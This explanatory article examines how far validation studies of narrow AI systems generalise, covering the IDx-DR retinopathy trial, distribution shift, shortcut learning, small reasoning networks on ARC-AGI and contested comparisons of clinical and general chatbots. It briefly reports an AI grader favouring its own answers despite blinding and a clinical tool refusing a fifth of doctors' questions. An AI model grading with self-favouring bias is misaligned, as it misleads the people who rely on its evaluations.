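# Whether validating a narrow AI system covers its behaviour beyond the validated task

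## What a validation study measures

A narrow AI system is built or adapted to do a single stated task, such as reading retinal photographs for signs of a disease or forecasting the weather. Hospitals, forecasters and regulators usually accept such a system on the basis of a validation study, which tests the finished system on cases its makers did not use to build it, with a reference answer for each case. A good result describes how the system did on those cases. How it will do in another hospital, five years later, on a rare case or on a question nobody tested is a separate matter, and statisticians and doctors have worked out a good part of the answer.

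The AI system IDx-DR, for example, examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices in the United States. The system flagged 87% of the participants who had more than mild disease and did not flag 91% of the others. Partly because of those results, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, authorised it in April 2018 for use without a doctor to interpret the image. Suppose a clinic abroad buys the system. Its patients are older, few of them have advanced disease, and its camera is a different model. Would the 87% and the 91% hold there?

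### Inside one study

Before enrolment began, an outside contractor locked the IDx-DR software and barred its manufacturer, IDx, from accessing it until the data were final. This prevented IDx from adjusting the software to the test cases, which would have produced a score that did not hold for new patients.

The practices recruited adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or lasting loss of sight. After four hours of training, clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures with one model of camera. Midway through, the recruiters began seeking people with poorly controlled blood sugar, because the trial needed more diseased eyes than ordinary recruitment would supply. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 319 were recruited that way. About 24% of the 819 had more than mild retinopathy, but the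 figure works out at 19% among the 500 recruited in the ordinary way.

Each case also needs a reference answer. Here a reading centre in Wisconsin supplied it. Certified photographers took a second, wider set of stereoscopic pictures, and three experienced readers graded them by majority vote. The system's output counted as correct if it agreed with those readers. An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in this study, and Abràmoff and colleagues think the more demanding reference standard is one likely reason for the difference.

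Systems of this kind usually compute a score for each case, and the trial used a threshold, fixed in advance, to turn that score into a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Researchers who want to compare systems without choosing a threshold often report the AUC, which is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

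IDx-DR flagged 173 of 198 diseased participants, a sensitivity of 87% (95% confidence interval 82% to 91%). The trial formally tested whether the data could rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and they did. The result is also reported alongside a higher sensitivity target of 85%, which lies inside the interval, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below that target.

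The interval accounts for chance in which participants were sampled, but not for the different kind of patient the clinic abroad would see. The main analysis also excluded 73 of the 892 people who finished the trial, 33 of them because the system rejected their photographs as too poor. Almost half of the 73 had a clouded or ungradable lens, compared with a tenth of those included. Strictly, the 87% therefore applies only to people whose eyes the camera could photograph adequately.

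### Intended use, shift and the routes to market

A manufacturer's statement of intended use specifies a system's purpose, users, patients and equipment. IDx-DR is intended for health care providers to detect retinopathy that is more than mild in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial's recruits fit that description closely.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after deployment, together with any change in performance it causes. Hospitals look for drift by tracking a system's outputs or rechecking a sample of its answers. An external validation deliberately includes some shift by testing a system on data from a different place or period than the training data.

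The word "validated" conveys little about what a study measured. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* points out that the term has no settled definition and that people wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) make a similar complaint in the title of their paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

A medical device can reach the US market by three routes, and the FDA requires different evidence for each. For 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that EyeArt, another system for diabetic retinopathy, received this clearance in 2020. De Novo authorisation is for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. IDx-DR took this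 route, and a device authorised this way can serve as the predicate for later ones. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices, such as heart valves. The manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and cannot rely on a predicate.

### Carrying a result to another population

A validation study estimates a system's average loss over P, the population that the study sampled. Each case has an input x, such as a photograph, and a correct answer y. The loss is the penalty for the system's output on that case, for example 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Q is the population in which someone wants to use the system.

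Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a toy example of what happens when P and Q differ. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester runs it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another runs it on 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both measured correctly, but Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, so a random sample of German cats and dogs would give 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure without new photographs by weighting the result for cats by 4/7 and the result for dogs by 3/7.

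The same thing works in general. Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of P and Q with input x, and let r(x) be the average loss on cases with that input. Then:

average loss in P = Σ p(x) r(x)

average loss in Q = Σ q(x) r(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × r(x)

An analyst can get the figure for Q by weighting each tested case by q(x)/p(x) and averaging again. This requires r(x) to be the same in both populations, which holds if the relation between input and correct answer is the same in both, a condition called stable answers here. It also requires coverage, which means that P contains every kind of case that Q contains. Formally, p(x) must be above zero wherever q(x) is, or the weight would involve dividing by zero. When answers are stable and only the mix of inputs differs, statisticians call the difference covariate shift. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate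 Shift* (2022) addresses this setting.

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, prove the result for prediction models and show how to apply it. Because q(x)/p(x) is unknown for real patients, they fit a second model that predicts, from a patient's characteristics, whether the patient came from P or from Q, and use the odds of Q against P as the weight. They tried this in a simulation in which the outcome became noisier as the input rose, and Q had more of the high inputs. A prediction model of exactly the right form had an average squared error of 22.5 on P and 45.8 on Q. Reweighting the cases from P reproduced the figure for Q. The model was no worse on Q at any given input, so its higher average error came from Q's larger share of high inputs.

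The proof holds even if the model is inaccurate, which is useful because the aim is to measure the model's error. However, the proof requires a strong form of stable answers. Equal averages at each input are not enough, because the squared error rises if the answers in Q scatter more widely around the same average.

Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, note that an analyst can in principle test coverage from the inputs alone, though this becomes hard when each case has many variables. Testing for stable answers requires correct answers from Q. Without them, the paper's approach is to work out how large a violation of the stable-answers assumption would change the conclusion. For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst multiplies the odds of a yes at every input by some factor, recomputes the loss in Q and repeats this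 over a range of factors. Any information about how common the outcome is in Q helps keep that range reasonable. If a clinic can get reference answers for a few hundred of its own patients, it is better to measure the loss in Q directly.

If Q includes cases that P lacks, the study provides no estimate for them. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) describes a model's predictions for such patients as extrapolation, "essentially 'guessing'". These predictions can still be good, but the grounds for them have to come from outside the study, such as an assumption that the trend continues in a straight line or knowledge of the mechanism.

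Only 12 of the 819 participants in the IDx-DR trial were Asian, too few to learn much about the system's accuracy in Asian patients. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the risk of ethnic bias is low because the system looks for specific lesions, such as tiny haemorrhages, that are the same in people of every ancestry. This is a sensible argument from biology and software design, but its support comes from clinical experience with those lesions and very little from the 12 participants.

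### Prevalence, and a clean record

If a system with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, close to the figures for IDx-DR, is used on 1,000 people of whom 24% have the disease, it correctly flags 209 of the 240 who are ill and wrongly flags 68 of the 760 who are not. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is 209 out of 277, or about 75%. If only 3% of the 1,000 have the disease, the system flags 26 of the 30 who are ill and 87 of the 970 who are not, and the positive predictive value falls to about 23%. A doctor used to three correct alarms out of four would then get more than three false alarms for every correct one, even though the software and its error rates had not changed.

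*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers set its threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases at each test site. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged X-rays that did show pneumonia, was 1.5% at the NIH, where 1.2% of all X-rays showed pneumonia, and 40% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% did. It was higher at Mount Sinai even though the classifier was slightly worse there at telling X-rays with pneumonia from those without, with an AUC of 0.695 compared with 0.750 at the NIH.

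The calculation for the two prevalences assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new population, but they may not, because each is also an average over the patients studied. IDx-DR caught 37 of the 38 participants with sight-threatening retinopathy and 136 (85%) of the other 160 participants counted in its sensitivity. A clinic that sees almost only moderate disease should therefore expect a sensitivity closer to 85% than to the overall 87%. The gap is small here, but it would be larger for a system that depended more heavily on advanced signs. The investigators had planned for this effect on specificity, and corrected the raw figure of 89.5% to 90.7% to account for the extra high-risk participants they had recruited.

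A different calculation applies when a study finds no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/n for large n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 3,000 cases and no failures, the limit is 0.1%. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding when to deploy AI systems, Srivastava (2026) states that establishing this limit requires at least 2,995 independent trials without a failure, drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate.

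Three thousand photographs of 300 people are not 3,000 independent cases. An upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate still allows up to 1,000 failures a year in a programme that reads a million images annually. Investigators can also count only the failures they notice. When a drug trial reports no events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long.

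The most serious limit is that the bound applies only to P. If the system always fails on a kind of case that makes up one in 10,000 of P, a sample of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of containing no such cases. The bound of 0.1% is then still true of P, where the failure rate is 0.01%. But in a population where such cases make up a tenth of the total, the system fails at least 10% of the time.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

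A test score on P may also not show which of many possible models a developer has. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training population. The score doesn't distinguish the models that would also do well elsewhere from those that wouldn't, so which one the developer gets depends on accidents such as the random numbers that set the model's starting point.

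Researchers trained fifty copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random numbers used in training. On the usual test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the usual test did little to predict its rank on the pixelated images.

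In an experiment closer to IDx-DR, researchers trained ten copies of a model for diabetic retinopathy and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies gave nearly the same probabilities of disease for the familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. The experiment was small, with 287 images from the new camera, and it is evidence of variation between copies more than of a general collapse in performance. Some copies performed well on the new camera, but a developer with only the standard test could not have told which.

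A validation study therefore provides evidence about a particular frozen model, not about the procedure used to train it. If a manufacturer retrains on the same data with the same code and gets the same score, it has a new model that may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of coverage, meaning that the training population does not contain the cases that would distinguish the candidate models.

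They distinguish this from a fault in which the training data make the wrong cue predictive, so that the best-scoring model on P has to use it. The classic example is the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, though its networks are now old. They trained a pneumonia classifier on pooled X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common in the Mount Sinai images, so ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from those two hospitals. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture, though most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

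The classifier trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so it got much of its 0.931 by telling the two hospitals apart.

To check the explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how much pneumonia rates varied between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on cases from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Testing only on new cases from the original hospitals would therefore have favoured the model that performed worse in Indiana.

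The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, which makes those AUCs imprecise. Part of the gap in prevalence also came from labelling, since the Mount Sinai labels counted a case as positive when the radiologist had merely raised the possibility of pneumonia. Similar images could therefore get different labels at different hospitals, and reweighting the images would not fix this. The pooled classifier did better in Indiana than the classifiers from either single hospital, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756. Pooling therefore did not obviously harm the model, but it made the internal test a poor predictor of external performance.

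Developers can sometimes train a model to ignore a shortcut, but only if they know about it. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek and Erion (2020) trained a classifier to ignore whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front, and it did better at outside hospitals than a standard model.

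### Six ways to go beyond the test

A system can be used in a different place, at a later time or with different equipment from those in its validation study. It can also receive rare or hostile inputs, or behave in ways the study didn't test. These changes make the inference from the tested population (P) to the new conditions (Q) less reliable in different ways.

Moving the system to another place is the mildest change, at least when the new clinic's patients resemble some of those in the trial and only the proportions differ. Reweighting is designed to correct for that difference, but it stops working if local doctors grade the same picture differently. Using the system at a later time adds another problem, because Q keeps changing and no study can sample next year's patients. A result that carried over well at first can therefore stop holding even if nobody changes the software.

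A validation study may not cover any case imaged with different equipment, because no image in the study looked quite like the new camera's images. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor to IDx-DR with a handheld camera, which takes one image per eye and captures less of the retina. The makers ran a new prospective study of this system at eight practices in 2023 rather than argue that the earlier validation covered it.

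Rare inputs may belong to P and still be missing from the sample, like the one-in-10,000 case above. Hostile inputs are worse because an adversary chooses them. An adversary who has found one kind of case on which the system fails can present only that kind, so that Q consists entirely of failures. The average loss over P, however low, does not limit the loss over Q in that situation.

Behaviour on a different task is furthest from what a validation study measures, because the loss is different. The IDx-DR trial scored only whether a person had more than mild diabetic retinopathy. Some participants had possible signs of glaucoma or macular degeneration, but Abràmoff and colleagues state that the trial was neither designed nor powered to measure accuracy on them. The trial therefore has no glaucoma scores that a clinic could reweight to estimate how well the system detects the disease.

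## Comparing specialised models with larger general ones

Makers of narrow systems often report that their system beats a general model many times its size, usually a large language model offered for many tasks. People may conclude from such a result that a small network that beats a chatbot at puzzles is good at reasoning, or that a medical chatbot that beats general ones on some set of questions is the better choice for anything a doctor might ask. Whether either conclusion holds depends on the cases in the test and on how the testers ran it.

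### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing a specialised model with a general one means validating both on the same cases, so which model scores higher can depend on the mix of cases. For example, if a specialised model answers 90% of drug questions and 60% of diagnostic questions correctly, and a general model answers 80% of both correctly, the specialised model would score 84% on a test with 80% drug questions and 20% diagnostic questions, but 72% if only 40% were drug questions. The general model would score 80% on both tests.

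The specialised model and the general one need to be tested on the same questions. Developers sometimes test only their own system and copy rivals' scores from someone else's table, which may be based on different questions. A shared test also makes the statistics easier, because the analyst can set aside every question that both systems got right or both got wrong and check whether one system's lead on the rest is larger than chance would explain.

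Giving both systems the same instructions can favour one of them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark of 1,100 tasks, built from 100 requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. It reports tests of general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. An added prompt that encouraged complete answers raised the general models' scores and lowered those of the clinical tools, probably because the tools' makers had already tailored the instructions. Clinical products also scored worse when staff typed in cases by hand than when the researchers used an API, a connection for automated queries, wherever both sets of answers were available. The two rounds of testing ran at different times, so product updates may explain part of the gap.

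Graders should not know which system wrote an answer, and replacing human graders with an AI model is risky. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had three general models repeat physicians' comparison of four systems. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers even with the names removed. Its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the physicians', averaging −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Using the three models as a panel raised the correlation only to −0.07.

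A model may also have been trained on the test questions, because companies train general models on huge amounts of public text, which can include published benchmarks and their answers. This problem is called contamination. To check for it, Wu and colleagues kept some cases private and trained two models to memorise the public ones. Both became nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the comparison showed that gap, which is good evidence that they had not memorised the answers.

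It also matters who ran the test and who paid for it. Even when grading is blinded, a company can choose the rival, the version and the task, and can leave a poor result unpublished.

### Tiny networks and the ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles in one study cited by *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025.

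In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released a network with 27 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Large language models have many billions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that the network, HRM, scored 40.3% on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. They presented HRM as a step towards "general-purpose reasoning systems".

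HRM was scored on different puzzles from the other two models. Its 40.3% came from the public evaluation set. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the harder version of the benchmark, lists the scores for o3-mini-high and Claude 3.7 as results on the semi-private set, which the organisers keep offline. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, then ran HRM on 100 of the hidden puzzles, and *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives the result as 32%. With only 100 puzzles, that score has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so HRM was roughly level with o3-mini-high and still ahead of Claude 3.7. But the table that lists those two models' scores also has OpenAI's o3 at 53% and an entry from the 2024 ARC Prize contest at 56%.

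ARC Prize still called 32% impressive for such a small model. If HRM had only fitted the public set, its score on the hidden puzzles could have fallen to 10% or less.

HRM contains two linked modules. One runs several quick steps, then the other uses the result to update once and give the quick module a new starting point. After a few such cycles, the network produces an answer grid. It then starts another round from its current internal state to refine the answer, for up to 16 rounds. During training, the software compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters after every round, a method known as deep supervision. The developers also create more training puzzles by rotating, flipping and recolouring the existing ones. At test time, the network answers many altered versions of each puzzle, and the software reverses the alterations in the answers and selects the most common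 answer.

Unlike an ordinary solver, HRM never receives a puzzle's example pairs together with the new grid. ARC Prize explains that each training pair carries an identifier that records which puzzle it belongs to and how the developers altered it, and the network learns to associate each identifier with a transformation. At test time it receives only the new grid and the identifier. It therefore cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifier was missing from its training, so its developers have to include the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles in the training data.

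HRM trains for hours on the puzzles' example pairs before it answers. This is legitimate, because every solver is allowed to use the example pairs and the answers to the test grids stay hidden. A language model instead reads the examples of an unfamiliar puzzle in its prompt and answers with its parameters unchanged. HRM's verified run, which combined training and testing, took more than nine hours, at a cost of about $1.48 per puzzle.

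To find out which parts of HRM mattered, the ARC Prize team changed them one at a time, a procedure called ablation:

- Replacing the two modules with a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, of the same size cost only about five percentage points, even though HRM used more computation.
- Allowing one round of refinement instead of none added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Training with many rounds helped even when the network had just one round at test time.
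- Training on the example pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles alone, without the 560 other puzzles in the original training data, gave 31% instead of 41%.
- Cutting the altered versions of each puzzle from 1,000 to 300 made almost no difference.

HRM scored 31%, three quarters of its original score, without learning from any puzzle outside the evaluation set. It could still learn from one evaluation puzzle how to solve another, and the team did not have time to train a separate network on each puzzle. They guessed that such networks would score about 21%, the score an earlier method achieved by training on one puzzle at a time. That method's network has only 76,000 parameters, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*.

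*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller successor to HRM that soon outperformed it. TRM, made at Samsung, is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It stores the question, its current answer and a set of working notes. In each cycle it updates the notes six times and then the answer once. Like HRM, it trains with deep supervision for up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 4.9%. The paper won first prize in the contest's paper awards, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

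Jolicoeur-Martineau accepted the finding that refinement across rounds explained most of HRM's score, but argued that the repeated steps within each round could contribute much more. On very hard Sudokus, training through all of those steps instead of only the last two raised TRM's accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%. So the recursion is useful, even though HRM's two-module hierarchy seems to matter little.

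TRM's developers also run it in a way that raises its score. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined the released network and attributed a substantial part of its score to voting over altered versions of each puzzle. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that having few parameters does not reduce such a model's computation proportionally, because the same layers run many times and the model processes many versions of each puzzle.

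The networks show that a very small model can learn a rule from a handful of examples if it can train on them and refine its answers. ARC Prize describes all the significant task-specific training of such networks as happening at test time. These results are not evidence that HRM can reason about a new kind of problem, because it has no way to accept one without further training. Its score also fell to 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same format with harder rules.

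The general models kept improving. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and Gemini 3 Pro with an added refinement procedure had scored 54%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2025), a summary of that year's results. *ARC-AGI and Small Models* reports scores of 70% to 80% for the leading language models, with the small networks still in single digits. The 2025 comparison partly reflected a few months when small networks and some well-known general models had similar scores.

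### Medical specialists tested by their makers

The case for specialised language models in medicine used to be stronger. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve models on three tasks that involved reading medical records. Small models trained on clinical notes did better than far larger general ones. However, the small models had also trained on labelled examples of each task, while the largest general model, GPT-3, got only a few examples in its prompt. The result was useful to a hospital that had labelled records and was choosing between those two methods. It was weaker evidence on whether medical training beats general training under equal conditions, and GPT-3 is now several generations old. Daniel Nadler, one of the paper's co-authors, founded OpenEvidence, a company that sells a medical chatbot.

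In 2024 the radiology company Harrison.ai reported that its model Harrison.Rad 1 had scored 51.4 out of 60 on questions in the style of a British radiology exam, in which candidates quickly decide whether X-rays are normal and name any abnormality. Most of the general models it tested scored below 30. However, the company chose the exam and ran the comparison itself, and the makers of those general models have since replaced them. The exam questions also require only short verdicts on single X-rays, which are a small part of a radiologist's work.

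*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) is John Snow Labs' fuller account of its own test, which compared the company's 8-billion-parameter medical model with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Doctors wrote 500 new cases, which guards against contamination, and physicians compared the answers without knowing which model had produced them. For summaries of patient records, they preferred the small model's accuracy in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 25%, and rated the two equal in 22%. On questions about a clinical note, the small model's lead narrowed to 35% against 24%. On open-ended medical questions without a document, it was five points ahead on accuracy but had no lead in clinical relevance, which Kocaman attributes to GPT-4o's broader knowledge.

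These results suggest how an advantage can fade between closely related tasks, but they are weak evidence of its size. The physicians barely agreed with one another about accuracy. On a common measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, individual raters scored between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the formula. The company had trained its model to be brief and then made brevity one of its three criteria. Kocaman describes the raters once as employees of the organisation and elsewhere as external contractors, and the paper declares no conflicts of interest.

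### General models against medical chatbots

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison with the opposite result. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin tested two clinical products, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, against three general models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Such clinical products usually look up medical literature and base their answers on it.

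The researchers used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations. They also took 100 questions that NYU doctors had put to an internal version of GPT in their daily work. For these, twelve physicians graded the answers without knowing their source, with three grades for each answer. They also graded Google's AI search summaries. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, reports these scores:

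| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (average, 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models scored higher on all three tests, but by very different margins. On MedQA, Claude answered three more of the 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence, a difference that chance could easily produce. On HealthBench, the clinical products trailed by at least 14 points. On the doctors' own questions, they trailed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The physicians' ratings showed no statistically significant difference in safety, but in their comments they often noted incomplete content and safety-relevant omissions in OpenEvidence's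 answers.

UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%. How refusals are marked can decide a ranking. If each of UpToDate's refusals received the lowest mark, its other answers would have averaged 3.68, higher than any general model's overall score. If the average leaves refusals out, its answers scored 3.17. A doctor may also prefer a refusal to a confident mistake, or may find a tool useless if it refuses one question in five.

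OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, partly on the grounds of contamination, since the questions and answers in MedQA and HealthBench are public. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the journal's peer reviewers had raised the same problem, and that the researchers had responded by adding the 100 doctors' questions, which no company could have used for training. Two outside experts who spoke to Spichak, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found that part of the study the most convincing. Ghassemi added that general models write more fluently, which may have helped them with the graders.

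Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, objected that AI models do the scoring in HealthBench and "tend to reward family resemblance". GPT-5.2 did get its only first place on HealthBench, which its own maker created, but favouritism among AI graders is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Gemini and Claude also beat the clinical products there by a wide margin. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the AI graders generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was the best of the four systems, although these graders compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each one against a list of criteria.

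The company also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the NYU researchers had asked for API access to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and the university required. The allegation is relevant to how the researchers chose the 100 questions, of which they published only a sample, but it does not show that the blinded physicians misgraded any answers. It may also be relevant to the researchers' suggestion, reported in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, that hospitals develop their own language models, since OpenEvidence says that NYU doctors were doing so.

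The lack of API access may also have affected the scores. Oermann told the reporter Katie Palmer that his team had to enter every query into the clinical products by hand. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, adds that clinical AI companies typically do not offer the automated access that makers of general models provide. If hand-typed queries tend to score lower, as they did in the tests by Wu and colleagues, the clinical products would have been at a disadvantage, though doctors also type their questions into these products.

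Three days after the NYU study appeared, OpenEvidence approached a different group, Feng and colleagues, about a new comparison. They took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers in their own specialties. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

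OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers worked for the company, and they fixed the analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the survey, so those who took part may be unusual. On accuracy, physicians with an OpenEvidence account favoured its answers by 34 points, and those without one by 23. Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

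Each kind of system did better on questions from its own users. The NYU doctors had chosen to ask a version of GPT, and the doctors in the later study had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. If doctors take different kinds of question to different tools, the two studies sampled different populations of questions, and both results could be right. Oermann said that the NYU questions were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. "Depending on how you use the models, you get different results," he told Palmer.

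But the choice of questions cannot be the only reason the results differ. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 14 points, although it had been far behind on the same benchmark in the NYU study. The two studies differed in who graded the answers, how they graded them and which versions of the systems they used. OpenEvidence has no public version numbers, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it changed between the studies.

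A third result comes from the NOHARM benchmark, which uses questions that doctors had sent to human specialists rather than to a chatbot. Palmer reports that in its July 2026 update, the four clinical tools, which included OpenEvidence but not UpToDate's product, made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Most of these errors were omissions. The benchmark's strict AI grader counted implied advice as missing, which penalises brief answers, but it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. On this evidence, some clinical tools are better than general models at giving complete advice on difficult outpatient cases, even if they do worse on exam questions.

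### From one task to its neighbour

A specialised model's advantage on one task is likely to carry over to another if the reason for it also applies there. OpenEvidence has such an advantage in citing real papers. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 references it gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as invented. Doctors quoted in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) had already praised it for this, and the general models they tested then gave them many invented studies. OpenEvidence looks up papers before it answers, so it will probably cite real papers on untested questions too. Lotan and colleagues did not assess whether the cited papers support the sentences they accompany.

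HRM succeeded by training on worked examples. Wang and colleagues also report nearly perfect results on Sudokus and mazes, for which a developer can supply a thousand examples. If a question comes up only once and without examples, the network has nothing to train on.

Often nobody knows why one model outperformed another. The NYU researchers could not say why the clinical products had lost, because the companies keep their designs secret. Without an explanation, a loss on exam questions is not a good guide to advice on real patients, nor is a win on summaries a good guide to open-ended questions. The only reliable way to learn how a model performs on another task is to test it on that task. AI weather models need separate tests on record-breaking events, even though they score better on average than physics-based models. Language models fine-tuned for one task also need testing on others,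 because fine-tuning may change how they behave on them.

Even a test on exactly the right questions measures only the system, whereas in practice a doctor reads the answer and decides what to do. In a randomised study of 101 physicians by Wu and colleagues, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans for their cases than those who used conventional resources. But they often left out good advice from the model, and they scored lower than many AI systems did on their own. A hospital that picks the chatbot with the best answers may therefore see a smaller benefit than the scores suggest.

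## Diabetic eye screening: approval for a single diagnosis

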